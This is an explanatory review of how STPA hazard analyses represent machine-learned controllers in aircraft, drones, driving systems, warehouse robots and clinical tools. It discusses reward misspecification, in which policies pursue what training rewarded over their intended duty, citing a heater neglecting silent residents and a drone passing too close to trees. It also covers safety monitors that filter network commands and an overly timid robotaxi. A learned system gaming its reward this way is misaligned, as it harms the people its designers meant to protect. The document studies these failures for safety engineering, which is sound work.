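# How STPA studies of machine-learning systems model controllers whose behavior is learned

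## How STPA describes a controller and what learning changes

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for identifying how a system could cause harm, preferably before it is built. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed it from her theory that accidents are failures of control, and engineers have since used it on spacecraft, nuclear plants, military aircraft, cars and large online services. STPA covers accidents in which nothing breaks, as well as the part failures that most older methods of hazard analysis focus on.

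Leveson's *An STPA Primer* (2013) points out that software can be perfectly reliable and implement its requirements perfectly, and still be unsafe. The stock example is the 1999 loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander, in which every part met its specification but the specification was wrong. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (2024), by Leveson's colleague John Thomas, describes what happened. The legs unfolded during the descent, as planned. The footpad sensors registered the vibration, which was within their design range, and sent a momentary signal to the computer, as required. The computer then shut down the descent engines, as specified, and the craft fell and hit the surface at about 50 miles per hour.

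A flaw of that sort is at least written in a document that others can read. A learned component, whose behavior comes from training on data or reward rather than from written rules, has no such document. Analysts studying a car, a cockpit or a coding tool with a learned component still have to represent it in the diagram, and published studies do this in quite different ways. The choice matters most for hazards that come from the component's goals, because STPA is much clearer about where to represent a controller's beliefs than where to represent its goals.

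### The four steps

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) teaches the method with the example of an aircraft's autobrake, a function that runs on a computer in the braking system and applies the wheel brakes on landing without the pilots touching the pedals.

The analysts begin with losses that the stakeholders consider unacceptable, such as the loss of lives, the aircraft or the mission. From these they derive hazards, which are system states that lead to a loss under worst-case environmental conditions. In the example, one hazard is that the aircraft comes too close to other objects on the ground, and a narrower version is that it decelerates too little after landing. "Brake failure" is not a hazard because it names a part and a cause, while the first step describes the bad state of the whole system without guessing how it comes about. Inverting a hazard gives a safety constraint,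 such as that the aircraft must slow down at a certain rate within a certain time of touchdown.

Next they draw the control structure, a diagram of controllers, controlled processes, control actions and feedback. The flight crew is at the top and can arm the autobrake or brake by hand. Below the crew is the brake computer, followed by the wheel brakes. Commands go down the diagram, while feedback, such as wheel speed and the state of the weight-on-wheels switches, goes up. A higher position means more authority, but an arrow means only that a command can be sent along that path, not that it will be obeyed.

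In the third step, analysts check each command for unsafe control actions (UCAs), which are actions or missing actions that lead to a hazard in a particular context. Two examples are "autobrake does not brake during the landing roll when armed" and "autobrake brakes during a normal takeoff." A UCA can take four forms: the controller does not provide an action that safety requires; provides an action that causes a hazard; provides an action too early, too late or out of order; or stops an action too soon or continues it too long. Analysts must keep a UCA even if a safeguard would catch it, because in the worst case the safeguard also fails.

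The last step is to identify loss scenarios, which explain why a UCA or a hazard would happen. For example, the wheel-speed signal can drop to zero for a moment during anti-skid operation. The brake computer then registers the aircraft as stopped and withholds the brakes while the aircraft is still rolling down the runway. Analysts can use a scenario like this to write a requirement, for instance that the computer must not treat a momentary zero as a stop.

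### Inside the controller

In STPA, a controller is a person, team or machine that issues control actions to keep a process within safety constraints. Its process model is its beliefs about the process it controls and the surroundings. Its control algorithm is the rule by which it chooses actions, given the process model and its inputs. Feedback is information from the controlled process that the controller uses to keep its process model accurate. These terms apply to people as well as machines. A pilot's process model is a mental model, and the pilot's control algorithm is a mixture of procedures, training and past experience.

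The context in a UCA must be the true state of the world, not the controller's belief about it. "Autobrake brakes during takeoff" is correct. The *STPA Handbook* describes "Autobrake brakes when it wrongly believes the aircraft is landing" as a beginner's mistake, because it includes a cause in a step that should contain none. This rule matters a great deal for learned components because it lets an analyst list a dangerous behavior correctly without knowing why the component would do it.

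The causes belong to the fourth step, and Thomas sorts them into four classes. He says they were already present in the Handbook, where the wording was looser. For the Mars lander the UCA reads "thruster controller disables the thrusters while the lander is in the air", and the classes come out like this:

| Class | What goes wrong | On the lander |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unsafe action despite correct feedback | The touchdown input correctly shows that the lander is in the air, and the controller disables the thrusters anyway |
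| 2 | Unsafe action from bad feedback | The lander is in the air, and the touchdown input does not show it |
| 3 | Correct action not carried out | The controller sends no disable command, and the lander receives one anyway |
| 4 | Correct action received, but the process responds wrongly | No disable command arrives, and the thrusters cut out anyway |

The real accident involved bad feedback, but Thomas finds a requirement that the real software lacked by asking how the controller could go wrong with good feedback. The requirement is that the software must block thruster cutoff unless a landing indication is active. He reports that the more formal procedure has found overlooked scenarios in every application so far. This is encouraging, but he is evaluating his own method, and many of the applications he lists are MIT theses and workshop papers.

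### Where the goal sits

Beliefs, then, have a box of their own inside the controller. Goals have none, although the theory behind STPA requires them. Leveson (2012), in *Engineering a Safer World*, lists four conditions for controlling a process, which she takes over from earlier work in systems theory:

- Goal condition: the controller must have a goal or goals, such as holding a setpoint.
- Action condition: it must be able to affect the state of the system.
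- Model condition: it must be, or contain, a model of the system.
- Observability condition: it must be able to find out what state the system is in.

Three of these are easy to find on an STPA diagram. Actions are the downward arrows, observation is the upward arrows, and the model is the process model. Leveson equates the goal with the safety constraints that each controller has to enforce. On that reading, the goal is assigned to the controller from outside.

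Leveson's simplest controller is a thermostat, and she places its setpoint inside the process model next to the current temperature, so the goal is stored among the controller's beliefs. The Handbook describes the whole control hierarchy in terms of goals. The autobrake has a narrow duty, the crew wants to avoid a rough landing, and air traffic control wants to get as many flights through as it safely can. Control actions are "always provided to achieve a goal". Yet Leveson and Thomas do not include a wrong goal among the general reasons why a controller might act unsafely, which they list as physical failure, an inadequate control algorithm, an unsafe input from another controller and an inadequate process model.

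Thomas comes closest to modeling a goal that no one gave the controller. His more detailed model of a controller includes responsibilities, and the first cause he lists for unsafe action despite correct feedback is "Responsibilities (e.g., desired end states)" that would produce the action. Responsibilities can be fixed in the design, selected in real time by a command from above, or adaptive, which he defines as "developed and changed by the controller as needed". An adaptive responsibility is a fair description of such a goal, but he gives it one line, and his sample scenario involves a fixed responsibility, in which a controller must by design always assign one thing to another.

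For conventional controllers the vagueness does little harm, because designers write the goal down. The Handbook's example states in one line that the brake computer is responsible for engaging the brakes automatically on landing or rejected takeoff, and links this responsibility to the constraint on deceleration. The rest of the design follows from the responsibility. To brake on landing, the computer has to know that the aircraft has landed, so its process model must include that state and it needs feedback from the weight-on-wheels switches. A reviewer can see if the responsibility is wrong. Because the goal, requirement and algorithm are nearly the same text, an analyst loses little by classifying a bad goal as a "flawed control algorithm".

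People are an exception. Nobody wrote the pilots' goals, and STPA has included human controllers from the start. Leveson writes that value systems can be treated as inputs to the controller, but that this "oversimplifies their role and origin", and she judged it too early to classify such influences. In *An STPA Primer*, she turns to incentives and advises that the most effective way to control behavior is to arrange the system so that people do the right thing out of self-interest. STPA therefore relied on analysts' understanding of people rather than on an assumption that their goals would be right by default, and analysts know a fair amount about what pilots want.

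### What training does to the goal

With a learned component neither support is available. In reinforcement learning, the designers write a reward function, a score for behavior, and training adjusts a policy until the score is high. The policy is the learned mapping from what the component observes to what it does. Designers who train on recorded examples choose the examples and a measure of error instead. In both cases they write down how to grade behavior. The goal, in the sense of the outcome that the policy steers toward across many situations, comes out of the training. It may match the responsibility on the diagram. It may match the reward function and not the responsibility, or it may match neither. (To say that a component pursues something means only this steering, and implies nothing about wanting.)

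In a hypothetical variation on Leveson's thermostat, a care home installs a learned heating controller whose stated responsibility is to keep each occupied room above 18 degrees. Its reward function deducts points for fuel burned and for every complaint from a resident. Some residents never complain, so a policy that lets their rooms go cold will score very well. The controller can do this with accurate thermometers and a correct forecast that no complaint will follow.

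The cold rooms are a goal-related hazard, meaning one that would remain even if the component perceived and predicted everything correctly, because it pursues a different goal from the one its designers or users wanted. In the care home, perfect perception and prediction would make the hazard worse, since the policy could more reliably identify the residents who don't complain.

The same cold room can have other causes. A thermometer on a sunny wall may read 21 degrees while the bed is at 15. This is a perception error, and perfect perception would fix it. A policy trained through mild winters may fire the boiler too late in a hard frost. This is a lack of skill, because the policy aims for a warm room but does so badly, and a perfect forecast of how fast the room cools would fix it. Some shortfalls would remain even with perfect information. An undersized boiler, for example, would leave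 the room cold, but not because the controller is pursuing the wrong thing, and the second half of the definition excludes such cases.

The test is harder to apply than to state. If the policy treats the resident's silence as evidence of comfort, it has a false belief and a good goal, but its record of cold rooms looks the same as before. An engineer can read and change a wrong setpoint on an ordinary thermostat without deciding whether it counts as a belief or a goal. For a learned policy, the analyst has to ask what it would do if it received a true report of the resident's comfort. A diagram alone cannot answer that, so someone may have to run the experiment.

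Thomas's scheme classifies the hazard as unsafe action despite correct feedback. That class also includes a processor fault, a correct signal wrongly interpreted, and a fallback mode that disregards the thermometer, so it places the problem in the controller without identifying it. Thomas then asks why the controller would make this decision, and his simplest advice is to ask the subject-matter experts, who on one real project answered in under 15 minutes. Engineers can do this for an algorithm they wrote. If they trained a policy instead, they can describe the training but may have to guess at the rest.

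The *STPA Handbook*'s category "inadequate control algorithm" loosely covers all this. The Handbook gives three origins for such a flaw: the specified algorithm is implemented incorrectly, the specified algorithm is flawed, or the specified algorithm becomes inadequate as things change. Each presupposes that someone specified an algorithm. If the reward function counts as the specification, the care home's specification is bad and should be rewritten. But if the specification is the written duty, it is fine, and training implemented it badly. These diagnoses call for different repairs, and the label "inadequate control algorithm" does not distinguish between them.

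### Three questions for every study

An analysis can therefore contain the right danger and miss where it comes from. Three questions show how far a given study got with a goal-related hazard:

1. Does an unsafe control action capture the behavior?
2. Does a loss scenario name what the component pursues as a cause?
3. Does a resulting requirement act on that cause?

In the care home, the answer to the question about control actions is yes for "controller does not heat an occupied room that is below 18 degrees", and an analyst can write that UCA without considering goals. The answer is not always yes, because the analyst's list of actions may be incomplete. Leveson and Thomas call their four forms of UCA provably complete, but they mean that the forms cover every way a listed action can be unsafe, not that the list includes every action. If the heating controller can also send messages to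 residents and the diagram shows only the boiler, the UCAs cannot include anything the controller does by message.

The question about loss scenarios is stricter. One adequate answer is "The policy balances warmth against complaints, and a resident who stays silent adds no penalty." Answers such as "the thermometer fails" or "the algorithm is inadequate" are not enough.

Requirements need the same care. Having a nurse check the rooms every night is sensible, and STPA has a standard form for constraints that limit the damage once a hazard has occurred. But the nurse fixes the cold room without changing the policy that caused it. A requirement that the reward function penalize cold rooms directly, or that developers retrain any policy that heats silent residents' rooms less, addresses the cause. The home may well want both kinds of requirement for safety, and the nightly check may be the more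 worthwhile one. The question is only whether the analysis led anyone back to the component's objective.

The answers also depend on who drew the control structure. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026), which applied STPA to a coding agent inside an AI company, points out that analysts use judgment to set the system boundary and decide what counts as a controller. It adds that other analysts with the same sources would plausibly arrive at different control structures and hazards, and it presents its own result as one defensible application of the method. A "no" to any of the questions is therefore evidence about one diagram, and another team applying the same four steps to the same system might have reached a "yes".

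## Vehicle and aircraft studies that treat the learned controller as opaque

The simplest way to show a learned component on an STPA diagram is to draw one box, label the commands that leave it and the feedback that enters it, and leave the inside blank. The analyst treats the controller as opaque and does not specify its beliefs, rules or goals. Most published analyses of vehicles and aircraft with learned components take this approach, which has more advantages than its critics usually acknowledge.

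### The case for an empty box

In STPA, analysts define what a component does for the system before they consider how it works. Failing to brake when a pedestrian is within stopping distance is unsafe whether the brake controller is a relay, a program or a neural network. Analysts can therefore start before a design exists. In *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*, Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022) did this for an aircraft controller that nobody had built yet. They had no trained policy to inspect, so they could only have guessed what the network would pursue.

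The worst-case rule also helps because analysts who assume that the controller may send any available command at the worst possible moment don't need to estimate how often a network misbehaves or explain why. By contrast, Hobbs and colleagues note that conventional verification of an autonomous controller may take hundreds of billions of hours of testing.

A limit on outputs also works whatever the cause of the unsafe output. In the care home with the learned heating controller, a mechanical valve that opens whenever a bedroom falls below 16 degrees protects the resident whether the policy misread the thermometer, reacted too slowly to a frost, or learned that it faced no penalty for cold rooms if residents didn't complain. Rewriting the reward function helps only if the reward function was the problem. An analyst who writes a goal into the controller's box may also be wrong about it, and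 later readers may mistake the guess for a finding.

This depends on someone setting the right limit. The valve works because cold is easy to measure and everyone agrees that it is bad. If a car hesitates a little too long at every junction, limits on individual commands won't catch the problem, because it never sends a command that an engineer could forbid outright.

### Common practice up to 2023

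Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023) collected the early work in *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*. They searched titles and abstracts for STPA or STAMP (the accident theory behind it) together with machine learning, learning-enabled systems, or robotics and autonomous systems, and found 144 papers. They dropped those that mentioned STPA only in an introduction, a related-work survey or a list of future plans, which left 59. After they removed duplicates and papers that didn't treat STPA and learning as one topic, 31 remained, published between 2015 and 2023. Eleven concern autonomous road vehicles, and the others range from ships and drones to collaborative robots and a smart television.

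None of the 31 papers modeled anything smaller than a whole component, although 17 of them modified STPA, mostly by combining it with another technique or tool. Qi and colleagues consider this level of detail sufficient for ordinary hardware and software, whose specifications engineers understand, but too coarse for a neural network, where a problem may come from one layer or from the data. A recount of their table shows that 29 of the 31 papers modeled the system only in operation. The other two, both on the safety and security of autonomous vehicles, also modeled development. Qi and colleagues responded with their own method, DeepSTPA, which extends the diagram to training and to the layers of the network.

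The survey is good evidence of how coarse the diagrams were but weaker evidence of what the analysts thought. Qi and colleagues recorded the property of concern, the object, any change to the method, the output and the process modeled, but not whether anyone had named a learned goal as a cause. A paper can do that in a loss scenario even if its diagram has a blank box.

In the thesis *System-Theoretic Process Analysis for AI-Based Systems*, Zimmermann (2022) applied STPA to openpilot, an open-source driving system from the start-up Comma AI. Zimmermann completed the control structure and the tables of unsafe control actions for braking, accelerating and steering. In the fourth step, where the analyst writes loss scenarios to explain why unsafe control actions might occur, Zimmermann found the neural network hard to express because it was a black box. Behavior that changes over time without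 leading directly to a loss was especially hard to express. One of the remedies Zimmermann discusses is a monitoring system, derived from the STPA results, that would turn the network's unsafe commands into safe ones.

### A neural network behind a safety monitor

Hobbs and colleagues built their whole analysis around such a monitor. They studied "Have Leash", a hypothetical flight test in which a neural network flies a wingman aircraft toward a piloted lead aircraft and joins it in formation. The wingman would be a specially equipped F-16 or Learjet with a safety pilot on board. The team assumed that engineers would train the network with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm in which one network chooses actions and another estimates future reward.

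On the diagram, the network receives position reports for both aircraft and sends pitch, roll, yaw and speed commands to the safety monitor. The monitor corrects any command that would bring the aircraft too close together or take the wingman out of its permitted airspace, and forwards the result to a control selector. The safety pilot's commands reach the selector by a separate path. An envelope monitor orders the selector to switch to the pilot if the aircraft exceeds limits such as a maximum angle of attack, or if the pilot asks for control. The network also sends the crew its current status and an "explanation of plan", which comes closer than anything else on the diagram to showing how the network works internally. Hobbs and colleagues mention that an analyst can draw a process model and a control algorithm inside a controller, but they draw neither for the network.

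The rule for the safety monitor is short:

u_act = argmin ‖u_des − u‖², subject to BC_i(x, u) ≥ 0 for every i

Here u_des is the command the network proposes, x is the state of the aircraft, and u_act is the command the monitor lets through. The monitor passes the network's command unchanged if it satisfies the safety constraints, and otherwise substitutes the closest command that does.

Each constraint BC_i starts from a safety margin h, such as the distance to the lead aircraft beyond the permitted minimum. The constraint requires the rate of change of h, plus a term that grows with h, to stay at or above zero. If that term were half the margin per second, for example, a wingman with 200 feet to spare could close at up to 100 feet per second. With 20 feet to spare it could close at up to 10, and with nothing to spare it could not close at all. The formula includes the aircraft's state and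 the network's command but not how the network chose that command, which is the argument for treating the controller as opaque.

Hobbs and colleagues list four unsafe control actions for the network:

| What the network does | Cause given | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Sends a command that would lose separation or control, leave the permitted airspace, harm the pilot or aircraft, or break envelope limits | Training that does not consider safety constraints | Train with penalties that account for envelope limits and soft safety constraints (desirable but not strictly enforced), or with the safety monitor active, or both |
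| Sends no command | A fault in the network component | Output a default value and notify the pilot |
| Sends no data to the recorder | A design flaw, or too little time to send the data | Check what the network records and whether it has time to do so, and alert the crew if it cannot |
| Sends a command too early or too late | The network falls out of step with the airframe and the monitor | Run all three from the same clock |

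Three of the causes could apply to any flight computer. The fourth, training that does not consider safety constraints, is specific to a learned controller and is close to a statement about the controller's goal. A network trained only to reach its place in the formation will steer for that place without being penalized for near misses. Better information would not help, because the network could know exactly where the lead aircraft is and still pass too close to its wing. The requirement addresses this cause by changing the training. Analysts who treat the controller as opaque can therefore still trace a hazard to the training objective, provided that someone on the team remembers to consider the reward function. The planned tests would have compared a network trained with the monitor against one trained without it.

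But that one line has to cover every dangerous command the network could send. For a dangerous command from the safety monitor, the same team lists nine causes, including corrupted position reports, a mismatch between feet per second and knots, and an operator's wrong entry for the minimum distance. The comparison is slightly unfair because the tables were work in progress and the effect of bad position reports on the network appears elsewhere, under the airframe. Still, the difference is to be expected, because engineers know how a monitor computes its output and can check each step for possible faults.

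The single cause also leaves out a network whose training did consider safety. Even if the reward function penalizes unsafe behavior, a policy may still behave unsafely when doing so earns more reward overall. On this flight test, that matters most for the soft safety constraints, which nothing on the aircraft enforces automatically. Under these constraints, the wingman should keep its nose at least 50 feet behind the lead's tail when the two are close, fly no higher than the lead, avoid abrupt maneuvers toward it, and stay out of its jet wash, the turbulent air behind the engines. Crossing jet wash quickly may be harmless, but loitering in it can damage the aircraft or cause a loss of control. The safety monitor does not account for jet wash. One requirement makes the safety pilot responsible for watching for it, and another requires that the pilot be told that the monitor offers no protection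 against soft violations.

Within the monitor's limits, the wingman's behavior depends on which behavior the network learned to favor in training and on how alert the pilot is. A network that had learned to linger in jet wash because it saved time on the way to its position would still satisfy both of the monitor's constraints. Treating the controller as opaque is safest for hazards that engineers have written as constraints, and much less safe for those they addressed only through the reward.

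### Mission phases in place of a control structure

In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) leave out the whole control structure, not just the contents of the controller's box. They argue that a policy trained by reinforcement learning maps observations straight to actions, with its control logic spread across a neural network, so analysts cannot isolate the decision behind any particular command. Applying STPA naively, they say, would mean analyzing every combination of state and action at once. They instead divide the mission into phases, which an analyst can find by splitting the mission in time, grouping the states in which the network shows similar internal activity, or asking experts where the task naturally divides.

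The argument is weaker than it looks, because the third step of STPA needs a command and a context, not the decision behind the command. Hobbs and colleagues wrote unsafe control actions for a neural network without isolating any decision in it. The phases do provide a manageable set of situations to test. In RL-STPA, analysts find loss scenarios by running the trained policy in each phase, disturbing it, and looking at when it fails. The disturbances include sensor noise, a partly blocked field of view, delayed inputs, sluggish actuators, fog, and wind of up to 40 miles per hour.

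The drawback is that the analysis leaves out everyone else. One constraint in the demonstration requires something to detect when the drone gets too close to an obstacle and prevent a collision. Without a control structure, the analysis has no controller to assign this task to. It also omits the person who decides whether to launch in a strong wind, although it ends by recommending a wind limit.

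The demonstration uses a small simulated quadrotor, modeled on the Crazyflie 2.0, that has to deliver a package in a forest. It must fly no faster than 15 meters per second, stay at least 0.25 meters from obstacles and drop the package within half a meter of the target. It carries a laser range sensor, satellite positioning and motion sensors. The team trained the controller with PPO for 20 million time steps, after 50 trial runs to choose the settings. They derived the reward function from two earlier papers on landing drones and describe it as comprehensive, covering the mission's objectives and basic safety constraints.

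The mission has three phases, which are takeoff and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and descent and landing. The published results concentrate on obstacle avoidance. The drone starts at a fixed distance from a tree and succeeds if it gets to the same distance on the other side. The team flew 20 episodes in calm air as a baseline and then added wind:

| Wind speed | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
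| 2.25 m/s | 100% |
| 4.5 m/s | 95% |
| 9 m/s | 55% |
| 18 m/s | 40% |

In calm air with three trees in place of one, the rate was 90 percent.

The samples are small, so even 20 successes in 20 flights are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. If the windy rates also come from 20 flights each, the gap between 55 and 40 percent is three flights and could easily be due to chance. The drop in success rate from calm air to winds of 9 meters per second is too large to be chance. Senczyszyn and colleagues conclude that the drone is safe to deploy around obstacles like those in its training and in winds of up to 4.5 meters per second. That conclusion is generous, because the drone failed one flight in 20 at that wind speed.

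They wrote four unsafe control actions for this phase, one for each of STPA's standard forms:

- UCA-1: the drone does not perform obstacle avoidance when it approaches a critical obstacle.
- UCA-2: it performs obstacle avoidance when no obstacle is present.
- UCA-3: it performs obstacle avoidance too late to avoid the obstacle safely.
- UCA-4: it does not apply obstacle avoidance with sufficient magnitude to keep a safe distance.

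"Obstacle avoidance" is an odd name for a control action, because it describes the intended result of the commands the drone sends to its motors. UCA-4, which matters most below, covers almost any way of getting too close to an obstacle except doing nothing or acting late. It is listed under actions that stop too soon or last too long, though it concerns the size of the action rather than its duration.

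To score the policy on this phase alone, the team used a separate penalty:

Penalty = −5 × (d_thresh − d_lidar) / d_thresh

The threshold d_thresh is the required separation, and d_lidar is the distance the laser sensor measures. If the threshold is 0.25 meters and the drone is 0.10 meters from the tree, the penalty is −5 × 0.15 / 0.25 = −3. The penalty is zero at the threshold and −5 at contact. Beyond the threshold, the formula as printed gives a positive reward, so the team presumably applied it only when the drone was closer than the threshold.

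### Separation violated in calm air

With no wind, every flight past the single tree succeeded, yet the drone came closer to the tree than the required 0.25 meters. Senczyszyn and colleagues write that this violation "does not lead to a loss scenario". They then changed the reward function to penalize close passes.

By their own definitions, the calm flights were hazardous, because the first hazard on their list is that the drone violates minimum separation from obstacles. A hazard needs a loss scenario even when no crash follows, but they gave none for the calm flights. They attributed the violations among three trees to UCA-4, insufficient magnitude, as they did most of the trouble in wind, where the drone reacted sometimes too weakly and sometimes too strongly. UCA-4 describes the calm flights just as well. But "insufficient magnitude" only restates that the drone went too close, and doesn't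 explain why a policy that could round a tree 20 times out of 20 kept the wrong distance from it.

One explanation is that the policy was doing what its training had rewarded. There was no wind, a single tree and no added sensor noise, so perception was about as easy as it could be. Success meant reaching the other side. If the original reward penalized close passes little or not at all, the tight line was the better one. Discounting alone favors a shorter path. With the team's discount factor of 0.99, a reward loses 1 percent of its value with each step of delay, so arriving five steps later cuts the value of any arrival reward by about 5 percent. On this reading the hazard is goal-related, and the drone would have flown the same path even with distance measurements accurate to the millimeter. The team's remedy was to change the reward function, which fits this explanation because people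 do that when they think the function rewarded the wrong behavior.

The policy may instead have lacked skill. The original reward covered "basic safety constraints", which may have included separation. If so, the policy was trained toward the right behavior but had not learned to fly precisely enough to achieve it. A quarter of a meter is a small margin for a drone that may travel at 15 meters per second. The remedy does not rule this out, since a new penalty can also help a policy learn a skill by giving it a clearer signal when it errs. Engineers often add such terms without believing that the old reward was wrong.

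The two interpretations lead to different predictions, and the team had most of what it needed to test them. The most direct test is to score two paths under the original reward, one that passes the tree at 0.15 meters and one that passes at 0.30. If the closer path earns at least as much, the policy was optimizing for the wrong thing. If the wider path earns clearly more, the policy fell short of its own objective. In the recorded flights, twenty passes at nearly the same short distance would suggest that the policy had learned to fly that close, while passes scattered on both sides of the limit would suggest poor control. Longer training on the unchanged reward would be a slower test, since it should reduce control errors but not change a learned tendency to fly too close.

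The goal reading looks somewhat better supported, mainly because the conditions were so easy and the success rate perfect, but it is far from established, and the observation itself is in some doubt. *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process (RLQP)* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2025), a set of slides on the same demonstration, labels the calm baseline "Minimum Separation Maintained". The success rates for the calm, three-tree and windy cases match those in the later paper, so these are probably the same experiments. The paper is the fuller account, and one of its countermeasures makes sense only if violations occurred, which is a reason to prefer it. The slides also report that adding wind to the training raised success in wind from 55 to 95 percent, but this improvement in robustness has no bearing on the distance kept in calm air. The paper leaves the results of retraining to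 future work, so it is not publicly known whether the new penalty kept the drone away from the tree.

RL-STPA is unusual on the three questions because it has an unsafe control action that captures the behavior and a requirement that acts on the reward, but no loss scenario connecting them. Senczyszyn and colleagues went straight from the behavior to a fix, which may have been the right one. Without the loss scenario, they cannot say whether the same flaw will appear in the landing phase, where a reward that penalizes risk too little might produce fast touchdowns instead of close passes. They do list "insufficient reward functions" among the sources of loss scenarios that their method can find, so they had recognized this kind of cause.

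Disturbance testing is also poorly suited to finding such hazards. Wind, fog and noise make the task harder, which exposes weak perception and weak skill, but a wrong goal is most visible when the task is easy. Here the team found the evidence in the undisturbed baseline, and only because they measured separation as well as success.

### Learned driving in 2025 and 2026

Most recent STPA studies of learned driving systems are short, and many come from companies. The analysts represent the learned component in different ways, and how much this choice matters depends on the type of hazard.

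Treating the learned part as opaque matters little when that part only perceives. *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Negri, 2026) analyzes robots that carry goods around Amazon's warehouses among human workers. A neural network combines laser and camera data into a picture of the surroundings. In the control structure, the network is a single box, next to boxes for a path planner, a motion controller and a simple safety check. Negri lists nine unsafe control actions, two of them for the network, such as outputting a wrong classification with high confidence when the input is unlike anything in its training. Most of the nine causes he presents are flaws in the process model. In one, the network fails on workers in yellow vests because they don't match its training data. In another, a gradual change in the lighting cuts its accuracy from 98.2 to 91.7 percent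 over three months.

None of the nine is a wrong objective, which is reasonable for this robot because the network only reports and other parts decide. Treating the network as opaque therefore loses little here. It also leads to the proposed remedy, a supervisor that watches for unfamiliar inputs and drifting accuracy and slows or stops the robot. Negri describes this as a framework still in development, with pilot trials yet to come.

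One entry does concern what the robot is supposed to do. The motion controller fails to slow down within two meters of a person, and the context given is that its process model has no proximity-based speed policy. This treats a missing rule about behavior as a missing belief, much as Leveson included her thermostat's setpoint among its beliefs. The distinction hardly matters in engineered software, because someone will add the rule either way.

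*PlusAI Safety Analysis Framework (SAF)* (Lathi and Dingli, 2026) describes how PlusAI, a developer of autonomous trucks, uses STPA. It models the driving system as a controller with a process model, which is the controller's internal representation of what it controls. In its example, a truck brakes hard on a clear highway for an empty plastic bag while a car follows closely behind. The unsafe control action is a braking command when none is required. In the loss scenario, the perception module mistakes the bag for a solid obstacle. The resulting requirement is that the module shall distinguish light, harmless debris from real obstacles.

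Lathi and Dingli's explanation is convincing for the empty bag, since on their account the truck would drive on if it correctly identified the bag. But a truck could correctly identify a flattened cardboard box and still brake hard because its training punished any contact in front and ignored collisions from behind. The same unsafe control action would cover this case, but better recognition of debris would not prevent the braking. Lathi and Dingli would have trouble recording the cause, because they define a loss scenario as an unsafe control action that originates in the process model, in a component such as perception or localization. They say elsewhere, however, that a root cause may lie in the control algorithm.

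Their other example shows how easily overestimating the likelihood of an accident can be confused with caution. A truck meets a cloud of dust from a construction site and slows more than necessary, "out of caution". The diagnosis is that the system overestimates the likelihood of a solid obstacle. That may be right, but caution normally means giving a lot of weight to an unlikely accident, and a truck can do that even if its estimate of the likelihood is accurate.

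*Using STAMP for the Modeling and Control Of Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (Pimentel and Guska, 2026) starts from a power blackout in San Francisco in December 2025, during which Waymo robotaxis stopped and blocked intersections. In its diagram, a fleet operator directs remote operators, who supervise the vehicles, and each vehicle's software is a single controller. The losses include crashes, congestion and blocked emergency responders. The first unsafe control action, UCA-1, is excessive caution, and its full text is "Timid driving behavior of the ego controller", where "ego" means the vehicle under analysis.

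That is not a proper unsafe control action, since it specifies neither a command nor a context. A proper one would be "Vehicle does not proceed through a dark intersection when the way is clear and it is blocking an ambulance." As a description of what went wrong, the original is more interesting than most, because timidity concerns how a driver weighs progress against risk. A robotaxi could detect that the lights are out, correctly predict that the other drivers will let it through, and still wait, if its training penalized a scrape far more than a blocked street. It could also be timid because it cannot predict what the other drivers will do, in which case better prediction would fix the problem.

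Pimentel and Guska present six loss scenarios from a numbered list of at least twelve, and all six lie outside the vehicle's decision-making: power cuts, lost or slow communications, overloaded remote operators, reckless drivers and stranded vehicles. These scenarios explain why the situation was difficult, but not why the car responded by standing still. The remedies apply to the fleet, with vehicles negotiating among themselves how to clear an intersection. Such a protocol might well get traffic moving, but the decision-making that made each car overly cautious would be unchanged at the next unfamiliar junction.

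The most direct criticism of treating the learned controller as opaque comes from work on end-to-end driving, in which a jointly trained model handles everything from sensor data to steering and braking. In *UniSTPA*, Kou, Lyu and colleagues (2025) object that traditional STPA draws such a model as a single black-box controller, which makes it hard for analysts to identify hazards from biased data, fragile models or "inappropriate optimization objectives". Their case study is an automated highway function. They split the model into modules for perception, navigation, and prediction and planning, and add the stages of development to the diagram, from choosing scenarios and preparing data to training and verification. For the deployed model, they still draw an ordinary control loop with the model as the controller.

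Kou and colleagues' table includes "Overemphasis on high-speed cruise efficiency at the expense of ramp merge safety", which is as clear a goal-related hazard as any in this literature. A car with that preference could see and predict every merging vehicle correctly and still fail to make room. They list the hazard as an unsafe control action of model optimization during training. They publish causes and requirements for only some of the unsafe control actions, and this is not one of them. They do trace poor prediction of lane changes to the weights in the loss function, the measure of error that training minimizes, and they require a redesign of that function. The redesign changes the objective in order to improve prediction, so perfect prediction would also have removed this second hazard.

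Kou and colleagues say that most of their unsafe control actions would have gone undetected if they had analyzed only the system in operation. This is largely true by construction, because an unsafe act of training cannot appear on a diagram that omits training. An analyst who drew the learned controller as a single blank box could still have identified unsafe behavior on the road, such as "vehicle does not slow when another vehicle is merging from a ramp", and could have required a monitor to enforce a gap. But the diagram would not have prompted that analyst to ask whether the car had been trained to prefer speed.

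## Clinical studies with the diagnostic tool and the clinician as controllers

A machine-learning tool in a hospital usually advises a doctor, for example by scoring a scan or raising an alarm, and the doctor decides what to do. Analysts applying STPA can model such a tool as a controller that acts on the doctor or as a source of feedback that the doctor uses, a choice that rarely arises with a self-driving truck. Published clinical studies do both, and one models the same alarm both ways.

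### Five control actions for a diagnosis

Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp (2026), in *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems*, treat the diagnostic tool as a controller. The tool is software that helps a clinician tell disease from health, and they test their ideas on magnified images of skin lesions. In their control structure, the clinician is responsible for running the tool, asking it for clarification, verifying its output and making the final diagnosis. The tool analyzes the patient's data and produces a diagnosis, and an explanation module inside it helps the clinician understand the result. The patient, the imaging equipment and the treatment appear only as context, in dotted lines.

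The analysis covers five control actions. The tool provides a diagnosis, and its explanation module provides an explanation. The clinician requests clarification, verifies the diagnosis and makes the final decision. A diagnosis is a control action only in a loose sense, since the tool cannot make the clinician do anything. Treating it as one is still useful because the analysts then have to consider how a diagnosis could be unsafe in each of STPA's four ways, as they would for a braking command.

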